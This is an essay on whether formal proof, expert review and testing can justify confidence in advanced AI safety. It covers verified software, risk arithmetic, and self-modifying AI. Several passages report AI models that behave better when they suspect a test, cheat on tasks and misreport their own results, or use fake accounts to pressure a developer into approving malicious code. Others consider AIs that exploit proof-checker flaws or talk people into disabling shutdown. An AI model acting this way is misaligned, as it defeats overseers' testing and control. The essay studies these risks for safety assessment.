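Mathematicians usually check one another's proofs by reading them, and they miss many errors. The writer Gwern collects examples in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* but admits that almost all the evidence is anecdotal. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed new mathematics, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport reports an acquaintance's guess of one error in 333. Nobody has measured the rate, as the gap between these estimates shows.

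Flawed proofs seem to reach true conclusions much more often than false ones. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting mistakes in the papers of David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, for a collected edition. She could repair them all without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to settle a famous problem about infinite sets. Gwern finds it surprising that flawed proofs are so often right, because bad methods usually produce bad results in fields such as psychology.

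There are exceptions. Mathematicians once built many conjectures on the belief that a certain kind of geometric object existed in infinitely many dimensions. Three mathematicians then proved that none exist in dimension 254 or above.

A developer shouldn't take much comfort from Hilbert's record. Mathematicians usually try to prove statements that examples and related results already give them good reason to believe. A team trying to prove its AI safe has chosen the statement because it wants to launch. Anders Sandberg, whom Gwern quotes, suspects that mathematicians' sense of what is true works only in their own field, and he sees nothing like it in risk assessment.

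### How verified programs have fared

The best evidence about machine-checked proof comes from seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A single bug in a kernel can therefore do almost any damage. The first proof, completed in 2009, covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C code that seL4 had at the time, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages.

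*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, including nine for general tools that others could reuse. The proof exposed 144 bugs in the C code, after testing and use by students had found 16. Many of the bugs the team found were simple typing mistakes, which one would expect ordinary testing to catch.

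According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a case in which the verified code departed from its specification, despite testing and use since 2009. In the same period, its developers found small defects in every category of code or assumption that the proof did not cover, including the start-up code and assumptions about the hardware and the compiler.

The compiler CompCert also comes with a proof and has a similar record. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. In a study that the seL4 project quotes, researchers used six years of computer time to generate random programs to make compilers fail. They found errors in the middle stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. They did find bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

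*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified research prototypes of distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay in agreement even if some of them fail. Two bugs were in specifications, three in verification tools, and eleven in the thin layer of unproved code that connected the verified program to the network and the disk. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

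Many of the bugs came from assumptions that probably seemed too obvious to check. One system relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Another relied on messages never getting lost or arriving twice. The most worrying bugs were in the tools, where two bugs could lead a verifier to accept an incorrect program. Three systems are a small sample, but as with seL4 and CompCert, the proofs worked as intended and the failures came from outside them.

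These programs are also tiny compared with anything a developer of advanced AI would launch. Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take about a hundred times the effort, or 1,100 person-years, given the 11 spent on the seL4 proof. Dividing a system into modules reduces the effort, but only if the modules are largely independent.

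Re-verifying code after a change can also take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues describe a change that affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke facts that much of the proof relied on. This is a problem for an AI that rewrites itself, and so is Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a system can prove about successors that reason as it does.

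### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a proof is finished and puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues explain why nobody should take that as the actual risk. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The proof gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. In one published example, that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure the argument gives.

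The numbers should be more pessimistic for an untested AI. Suppose the risk stated in the proof is one in a billion, but the proof has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the risk is 10% if it is. The total risk is then about 0.1%, a million times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the proof is unsound, so halving the chance of that would halve the total. Lowering the stated risk to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference.

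Ord and colleagues argue that almost any correction to a risk estimate already close to zero will raise it, whereas extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a middling estimate as raise it.

An argument can fail because its underlying theory is inadequate, because the model built from that theory is inadequate, or because someone made a mistake in the calculations. The chance that the whole argument is sound is P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculations are good enough. If a team puts the first two probabilities at 99.5% each and the third at 99%, the argument has about a 2% chance of being unsound. A perfect checker would raise P(C) to 100%, but about a 1% chance would remain, because checking the calculations doesn't test the theory or the model.

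A 1% chance of a flaw seems optimistic for the first safety proof of a new kind of AI. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower limit on the share that are flawed, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% or 2% of drug administrations. If the chance of a flaw in the safety proof were 20%, the total risk would be 2%.

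The other unknown, P(X|not A), is roughly the risk the team would assign to its design if it had no proof. Earlier testing and repair therefore still lower the residual risk. A proof with a 20% chance of being unsound leaves a residual risk of about 1% if that earlier work has brought the risk down to 5%, but 10% if it has brought the risk down only to 50%.

A second argument can reduce the risk further if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being unsound, would both be unsound once in ten thousand cases. But two proofs against the same specification are not independent, because a mistake in the specification ruins both. A team with another month should probably have outsiders attack the specification and the model instead of proving the same statement a second way.

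### Can anyone specify "safe"?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for basing AI safety on proof or something close to it. It proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including where those effects are uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that, according to the world model, either the AI meets the specification or the probability that it doesn't is below some limit.

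Their main argument is that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% a decade. This is a good argument for having a theory, but engineers had many collapsed bridges to learn from, and a developer may not get a second chance after a failed launch.

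The central difficulty is the specification, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, so the proof would need an extremely detailed world model. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to identify a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

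A team could use something easier to measure in place of harm, such as the number of injuries reported. That number might rise and fall with actual harm in ordinary circumstances, but stop doing so once a powerful AI is working to keep it low, for instance by preventing people from reporting injuries.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so this problem is not unique to theirs. This is only partly convincing, because a tester, unlike a verifier, can recognise a bad result that nobody thought to define beforehand.

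The world model raises similar problems. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect good enough data about the starting conditions. Even simple devices are hard to model. In the seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney says that the datasheets programmers would normally use to model a hardware device are often incorrect or incomplete.

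Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% after a million steps, which an AI acting once a second would complete in less than twelve days.

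They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so if an AI is dangerous, a good world model must be possible. However, the AI's model could be accurate without people being able to read and check it. The AI also needs only one plan that works, whereas the proof has to cover everything the AI might do.

A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* complains that verification has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. But moving the problem can help, because reviewers can question an assumption once it is written down, such as that messages never arrive twice. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs by questioning assumptions of this kind. For an AI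 in the open world, though, the list of assumptions may be too long for anyone to review before a rival launches.

Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests a more radical way around the difficulty. Developers should use their most powerful neural networks to discover new algorithms and write them as ordinary code with proofs, then deploy only the code and not the networks. For example, if an AI found a better way to fly a rocket to a space station, people would ask it for a verified program to steer the rocket rather than let the AI steer.

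This works well when people can specify the job, as they more or less can for steering a rocket. It's less clear how it would work for medical advice or running a business, where people use neural networks because nobody can write down the rules. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into code. Even if he is right, a developer that follows his advice gives up launching the self-modifying AI and would still have to deal with a rival that launches one.

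### What AI has made cheaper

Writing proofs now takes much less labour. In DafnyBench, a set of test problems, an AI gets a program stripped of the hints that a verifier needs and has to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to 89% for the strongest single model in a later one. For 96% of the problems, at least one of the models succeeded.

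Writing both the program and the proof from a specification, which Tegmark calls "vericoding", is harder. He reports success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), and progress since then has been fast. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) still used a theorem from seL4, which human experts had proved in three steps, to show why language models struggled with real software. By September 2026, as Trail of Bits mentions, Anthropic had announced a complete 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

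AI has also produced a useful verified program. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, used about 660 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent over two months to build lean-zip, a library for compressing files. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which another AI received a copy of the code without the proofs and searched for bugs with more than 105 million automatically generated test runs.

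The attack exposed no memory errors in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip, but it did expose a serious one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses and every proof about a Lean program assumes is correct. It also showed that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip if it declared an impossibly large amount of data. That crash happened in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. AI had done the work in months, but the bugs were in the same kinds of places where Fonseca and colleagues had found them nine years earlier.

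The specification problem has shrunk much less. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, so they can rely on 13 million lines that no person will ever read, provided the checker is sound. The lean-zip theorem is nearly as short, but on its own it would also hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged, so lean-zip needed proofs of other properties too. Nobody has a one-line statement of safety for an AI in the open world, and a longer one leaves more room for this kind of mistake.

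Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates conflict. This could save a team months, but people would still have to decide which candidate described what they wanted. They would also have to consider whether the AI helping them had the same faults as the one being verified.

An AI trained to get proofs accepted may also exploit any flaw that gets a proof past the checker, such as a forgotten shortcut, a weakened specification or a bug like the one in Lean's string-cutting operation. Mathematicians who make mistakes are usually trying to prove something true, which may be why so many flawed proofs have true conclusions. Errors that rarely happen by accident could become common when a powerful AI searches for them. A team using AI-written proofs therefore needs to settle the specification beforehand, list every assumption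 in the finished proof, and run the proof through several independent checkers.

Proof may be most useful for the systems around an AI, whose specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI hardware that stops working after a set time. The seL4 proofs show that, on a correctly configured system, one program can't alter another's data without permission. DARPA, the American military research agency, invited people at a hackers' conference in 2021 to take over a drone protected by seL4. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

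A team that wants to build an AI and hold it back could run it on such a system. The proof doesn't depend on what the AI is like, so the team wouldn't have to repeat it whenever the AI changed. But the proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and it doesn't rule out leaks through the timing of operations. It also wouldn't stop the AI from persuading someone to give it more access.

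## How confidence grows with review and testing

A proof can't show that its own specification is right or that its model matches the world. To check these, a team needs people to read the design critically and testers to run the system. One fatal flaw is enough to reject that version. Finding no flaws is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the reviewers and testers were to find a fatal flaw if there was one.

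### What a clean review is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the exact amount. Let d be the chance that a reviewer would catch a fatal flaw if the design had one. If reviewers never report a flaw that isn't there, a clean review changes the residual risk r to

r(1 − d) / (1 − rd).

The arithmetic is simpler with odds, meaning the probability of a flaw divided by the probability of none. Each clean review multiplies the odds by 1 − d, where d is the chance that a reviewer would catch an existing flaw. Suppose a team starts with a 50% chance of a fatal flaw, or odds of 1, and each reviewer would catch it 60% of the time. The odds fall to 0.4 after one clean review, 0.16 after two and 0.064 after three, which correspond to risks of about 29%, 14% and 6%. The third review lowers the risk by only 8 percentage points, compared with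 21 for the first, even though the reviewers are equally good.

These figures hold only if the reviewers err independently, so that a flaw one reviewer missed is no harder for the next to find. This could fail in two simple ways. Half of all fatal flaws might be easy, with each reviewer catching 90% of them, and the other half hard, with each reviewer catching 30%. Or a fifth of fatal flaws might be invisible to every reviewer, with each catching 75% of the rest. In both cases a single reviewer still catches 60% of all fatal flaws.

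| Clean reviews | Risk if errors are independent | Risk if half the flaws are hard | Risk if a fifth are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 15% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.4% | 17% |

If some flaws are just hard to find, more reviews still lower the risk slowly, but if some are impossible for any reviewer to find, the risk never falls below about 17%. After two clean reviews the risk is 20% in both cases, and the team can't tell from its record which case it is in.

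Programmers who work separately still make the same mistakes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two particular versions would have failed together about once in two million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers who never met will stumble on the same ones. Reviewers of an AI design who trained in the same few places and read the same papers have even more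 reason to miss the same things.

A team also has to estimate d. It can plant faults in a copy of the design and count how many the reviewers find, although it can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of. Or it can have two reviewers work separately, then compare their lists. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second reviewer caught half of the faults the first one found. That suggests there are about 30 faults in total, of which the two have found 25. But if the reviewers share blind spots, their lists overlap more, and the team underestimates how many faults remain.

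### A weakness that two years of review missed

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American government standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, worked with the model and mostly managed the project.

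The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. The experts had a clue to this weakness, because earlier researchers had published a proof that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently would have an attack. Those researchers left open whether HAWK's structure contained one that could be found efficiently.

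Anthropic had an interest in making its model look good, but the attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so others can check it. The case can't provide a catch rate for expert reviewers, because nobody has said how many sound schemes they approved or how many schemes the model searched without success. The same standards programme had caught other flaws before anyone used the schemes. It rejected one candidate, SIKE, after researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

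Two details in Anthropic's account show why a clean review may be weak evidence. Several copies of the model worked on HAWK together, and the first copy to examine the key idea dismissed it as infeasible before a second made it work. When another researcher set the model to attack a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, its early runs ended with reports that such a well-studied cipher had no easy weaknesses to find. After some prodding, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. If the researcher had stopped at the early reports, they would have looked just like a clean review, even though the model had barely tried. If a reviewer doesn't really look, d is zero and a clean result doesn't change the odds.

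The table's last column shows the value of a new kind of reviewer. After ten clean reviews, the risk is about 17%, and another hundred from the same reviewers wouldn't lower it. One clean review from somebody who would catch 60% of the flaws the others can't see lowers it to about 7%. A developer might therefore do better to wait a month for a stronger reviewing model than to spend the month repeating old checks. The benefit is smaller if the reviewing model is closely related to the AI under review, since the two may have the same faults. People may also become the bottleneck. The model took a week to devise its attack on AES, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it worked.

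### How much testing can show

Testing allows a more exact calculation, provided that the tests resemble real use. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to exp(−pN) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so after N trials without a failure, a team can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N. For example, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the team can say with the same confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand trials.

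This method is practical for ordinary reliability targets but not for extreme ones. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures in an airliner's critical systems to be rarer than one in a billion hours of operation. By the 3/N rule, showing that takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

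AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model quickly. If an AI will take a million consequential actions in its first year, and its developers want less than a 1% chance of catastrophe in that year, the chance per action has to be below one in 100 million, which calls for 300 million clean trials. A large company might manage that many. It is harder to make the trials a fair sample of what the AI will meet after launch, and to tell when one has gone wrong. Butler and Finelli remark that judging whether a program's answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Experts might need weeks to assess an AI's plan for running a power grid.

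Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. On plausible assumptions, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A year without failure gives an even chance of a second such year and only a 9% chance of ten more. To be 99% sure of one more year, the observer would have to watch for 99 years. Prior knowledge can justify more confidence, but it has to supply most of the evidence. Someone who can test a program for a thousand hours, and wants to show that it will typically run for a million without failing, essentially has to believe that it will before testing starts.

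A developer's good record is weak evidence for the same reason. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight well-behaved models, the chance that the ninth behaves well is 90%. This assumes the ninth is similar to the first eight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and a self-modifying AI would presumably differ more from its predecessors than most products do.

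### Why the yield falls

So far the design has stayed the same while the team learned about it. When testers also repair what they find, the early repairs usually reduce the failure rate the most. Butler and Finelli cite a program that still failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed. Removing two more bugs cut this to 0.26%, and removing another three cut it only to 0.08%. If that trend continued, meeting the standard for an airliner would require removing 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

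Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a military-style command and control system, where programmers repaired a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The testers had to roughly quadruple the total testing to halve the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini had consistently seen such diminishing returns in their other work. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, so the ones that remain are rarely triggered, and removing one of them hardly lowers the overall failure rate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

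A rare fault might not matter in a payroll program, but in an AI that runs as millions of copies, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running would appear several times a day. A fault that appears only when the AI has a real chance to seize control might appear just once, and no amount of ordinary use would expose it beforehand.

A repair may also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault can be. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make them worse as better, so reliability levels off. To trust a repair, the team has to test again for a long time without a failure. If the team finds a serious fault in the last week before launch, it has to restart its record of failure-free testing from almost nothing, which is difficult for a developer in a hurry.

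### The probability of perfection

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) presents a way for proof and testing to support each other. The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut the reactor down. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail at most once in every thousand times it was needed. The backup is so simple that it might have no design faults.

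If a main software system and its backup each fail once in a thousand times, they will fail together more often than once in a million, because they tend to fail on the same difficult occasions. Assessors can instead ask how likely the backup is to be imperfect, meaning that it has any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Littlewood and Rushby prove that if assessors know this probability, p_B, and the probability that the main system fails on a given occasion, p_A, then the chance of both systems failing on that occasion is at most p_A × p_B.

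The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup is perfect doesn't change from one occasion to the next. A perfect backup never fails, and the bound covers the worst case, in which an imperfect one fails every time the main system does. If the main system fails one time in a thousand and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the risk on each occasion is at most one in 100,000. The main system's failure rate comes from testing, while the estimate for the backup comes mostly from proof and simplicity. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* found that wrong proofs often have true conclusions, so a mistake in the proof doesn't necessarily mean the backup is faulty.

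A developer could apply this to an AI with a small, verified shutdown system. The bound already assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does, so it would hold even if the AI searched for faults in the backup. But the backup would count as perfect only if it worked against anything the AI might try, including persuading someone to disable it. This is a much stricter requirement than at Sizewell, where the reactor does not try to defeat its shutdown system.

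Assessors don't know the two numbers, and multiplying their best guesses can understate the risk. Suppose they think it equally likely that the team did good work, making both numbers 0.1%, or bad work, making both 10%. Each number is then about 5% on average, and multiplying the averages gives 0.26%. The true average risk is 0.5%, almost twice as high, because the two numbers are high or low together. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues were still working on this problem years later in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

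The idea also helps with a single system. Strigini and Wright note in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* that it can support a claim that a system will never fail in its lifetime. Supporting that claim with failure rates would take an impossible amount of testing. If proof and design work justify 90% confidence that an AI has no fatal flaw, the chance that it never fails fatally is at least 90%, however long it runs. If tests would expose a fatal flaw half the time, a clean result raises this to about 95%. This increase again depends on the tests being able to expose the flaw.

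### Before launch and after it

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that tests cannot expose the most important flaws. In its example, someone is considering making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country, and first makes him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the position. Bob might behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

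Testers could try to convince an AI that it has a real chance to take over, but an AI that falls for this is less capable than the one they are worried about. They could instead study its internal workings and look for states that predict betrayal. They would then depend on a theory of how those states change as the AI becomes more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the testers to scientists who know only Newton's physics and have to send a package to another star at close to the speed of light. The mission would fail even though Newton's physics had made successful predictions for two centuries.

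For such a flaw, d is close to zero, so by Bayes' rule clean tests hardly change the odds. How serious this is depends on what share of fatal flaws are of this kind, which nobody knows. Some flaws that matter after launch surely also show up in weaker systems, just as Bob might turn out to be a bully in his mock town. The Newton example is also a little unfair, because its scientists have never seen anything move that fast, while AI developers can watch for changes as models improve step by step. A developer could look for trends across several generations of models and treat an unexplained change as a warning. That would help with faults that grow gradually, but it would miss a system that behaved well until it could win.

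### Models that suspect a test

Another weakness of tests, which developers can already measure, is that current models often realise they are being tested, and some of them behave differently as a result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher posting as peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model at first seemed almost unbelievably honest, but when peralice looked closely at some runs, it had misreported the numbers in its own code.

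Anthropic's own audit of a related model, Mythos 5.2, found similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked a suspicion of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

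Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose improved its score substantially, and telling it a false one lowered the score. A model that guesses wrongly what the testers want may therefore fail a test even though it would behave safely in ordinary work. This is reassuring about those six models, but it shows that a test score can understate a model's safety as well as overstate it.

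During a test by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the newer models' awareness of being tested. Better training would mean the launch risk has fallen, but if the cause was awareness, the risk may be unchanged and the tests have become less useful.

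Suppose a flawed model recognises a test 80% of the time and then behaves perfectly, and that the test catches it 60% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test. The test then catches the model only 12% of the time. A clean result lowers a 50% risk that the model is flawed to 47%, compared with 29% if the model never recognised tests. More tests would help even less than this suggests, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. A developer also cannot count on watching the system closely once it is running. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, including in tests before release.

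### What tests can still rule out

Testing is still useful, because bad behaviour in a test is much stronger evidence than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real. Otherwise a developer could dismiss any bad result on those grounds.

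Tests also show large differences between models. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model about 30%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A model that cheats most of the time when it has little to gain is clearly unfit to launch, and a test that takes fairly few resources is enough to establish that.

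Suppose a team thinks its design has a 30% chance of being terrible, a 20% chance of being subtly but fatally flawed, and a 50% chance of being sound. A terrible design fails the main test 95% of the time, a subtly flawed one 10%, and a sound one 1%. If the design passes, the chance that it is terrible drops from 30% to 2%, but the chance that it is subtly flawed rises from 20% to 26%. The total risk falls from 50% to 28%. A second pass, even if independent of the first, lowers it only to 25%. The first round of testing is therefore very valuable even to a developer with a rival close behind, and a rival that skips it takes a much larger risk than one that stops after it.

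### The shape of the curve

How r changes over time depends on which of these effects is strongest. A review that finds a serious flaw may leave r higher than before, even if the team repairs the flaw, because the team has learned that its earlier checks were worse than it thought. On average, though, checking and repair should lower r, and the evidence suggests three main ways it could fall.

The checking rate k is constant if each month's work removes the same share of the remaining risk, as it would if reviewers were independent and repairs succeeded. If the work removes the large faults first, k falls as the work continues, as it did in Littlewood and Strigini's test data. If no available check can detect some of the flaws, the risk r approaches a floor. The table compares these three cases for a design whose risk starts at 20% and falls to 18% after one month. The second row assumes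 that the risk eventually halves each time the total work quadruples, and the third assumes a floor of 5%.

| How r falls | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 18% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| More and more slowly | 18% | 12.9% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Towards a floor of 5% | 18% | 11.4% | 7.7% | 5.5% |

By the end of the second year, k has dropped from 10% a month to under 2% in both of the less favourable cases. A new method of checking can raise k again, as the AI attack on HAWK did for cryptography, and can lower the floor. A team that sees its risk fall by a tenth in the first month can't tell from that drop which curve it is on. If it assumes a constant rate, it will expect a risk of 1.6% after two years, but the actual risk could be nearly five times as high.

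## Why self-modification demands more confidence

Review and testing give a team evidence about the design it examined. If the AI then rewrites itself, the system running a year later may have little in common with that design, and the evidence still applies only if the AI preserved whatever made the original safe. Yudkowsky thought self-modification called for a much higher standard of evidence, because an AI that rewrites itself many times has many chances to go wrong.

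### Small risks over many rewrites

His argument, which appears in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) and in LessWrong discussions at about the same time, has four premises:

1. A self-improving AI makes a very large number of successive changes to itself, perhaps a billion.
2. Some of those changes affect the code that represents or interprets its goals, where a mistake could be catastrophic.
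3. If each such change has its own independent chance of corrupting the goals, even a tiny chance adds up to near certainty.
4. Testing can't make the chance per change small enough. Proof can, because a proof is as strong as its axioms, the statements it takes for granted.

He concluded that an AI should make changes of this kind only on the strength of something like mathematical proof.

If each of n rewrites has an independent chance p of corrupting the goals, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one corruption over a million rewrites is about 63%. To keep that chance to 1% over a billion rewrites, p must be about one in 100 billion. By the 3/N rule for testing, showing such a low rate with 95% confidence would take 300 billion trial rewrites without a failure, 300 times as many as the AI will make.

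Even a machine-checked proof can rest on a wrong specification or model, but proofs that start from the same axioms share that weakness instead of each adding a new one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the axioms are false. If they are true, all billion proofs hold, so the total risk stays at about 2% however often the AI rewrites itself. Yudkowsky wanted to stop the risk from growing with each change. He thought proof suited only certain kinds of change at certain stages, mainly early on, when the AI is altering code inside a computer chip, where events are almost perfectly predictable.

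Proof is less helpful for claims about the world outside the chip. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an AI must start from assumed probabilities about its environment, so its proofs about that environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Proofs in pure mathematics don't depend on such assumptions. An AI could therefore prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, but it would struggle to prove much about a new way of learning from experience, which seems much more likely to change the AI's goals.

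### Whether the risks add up

Readers on LessWrong disputed the third premise in 2012 and 2013. One pointed out that the risk might shrink with each rewrite. If the risks are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to only about 1.1%. Someone replied by asking why independent risks would fall like that unless people or other AIs solved many problems for the system along the way. An AI that got better at checking its own work might provide this help itself, but a tenfold improvement at every rewrite is a lot to expect. If the risk of the nth rewrite is 1% divided by n, the total grows without limit, though slowly.

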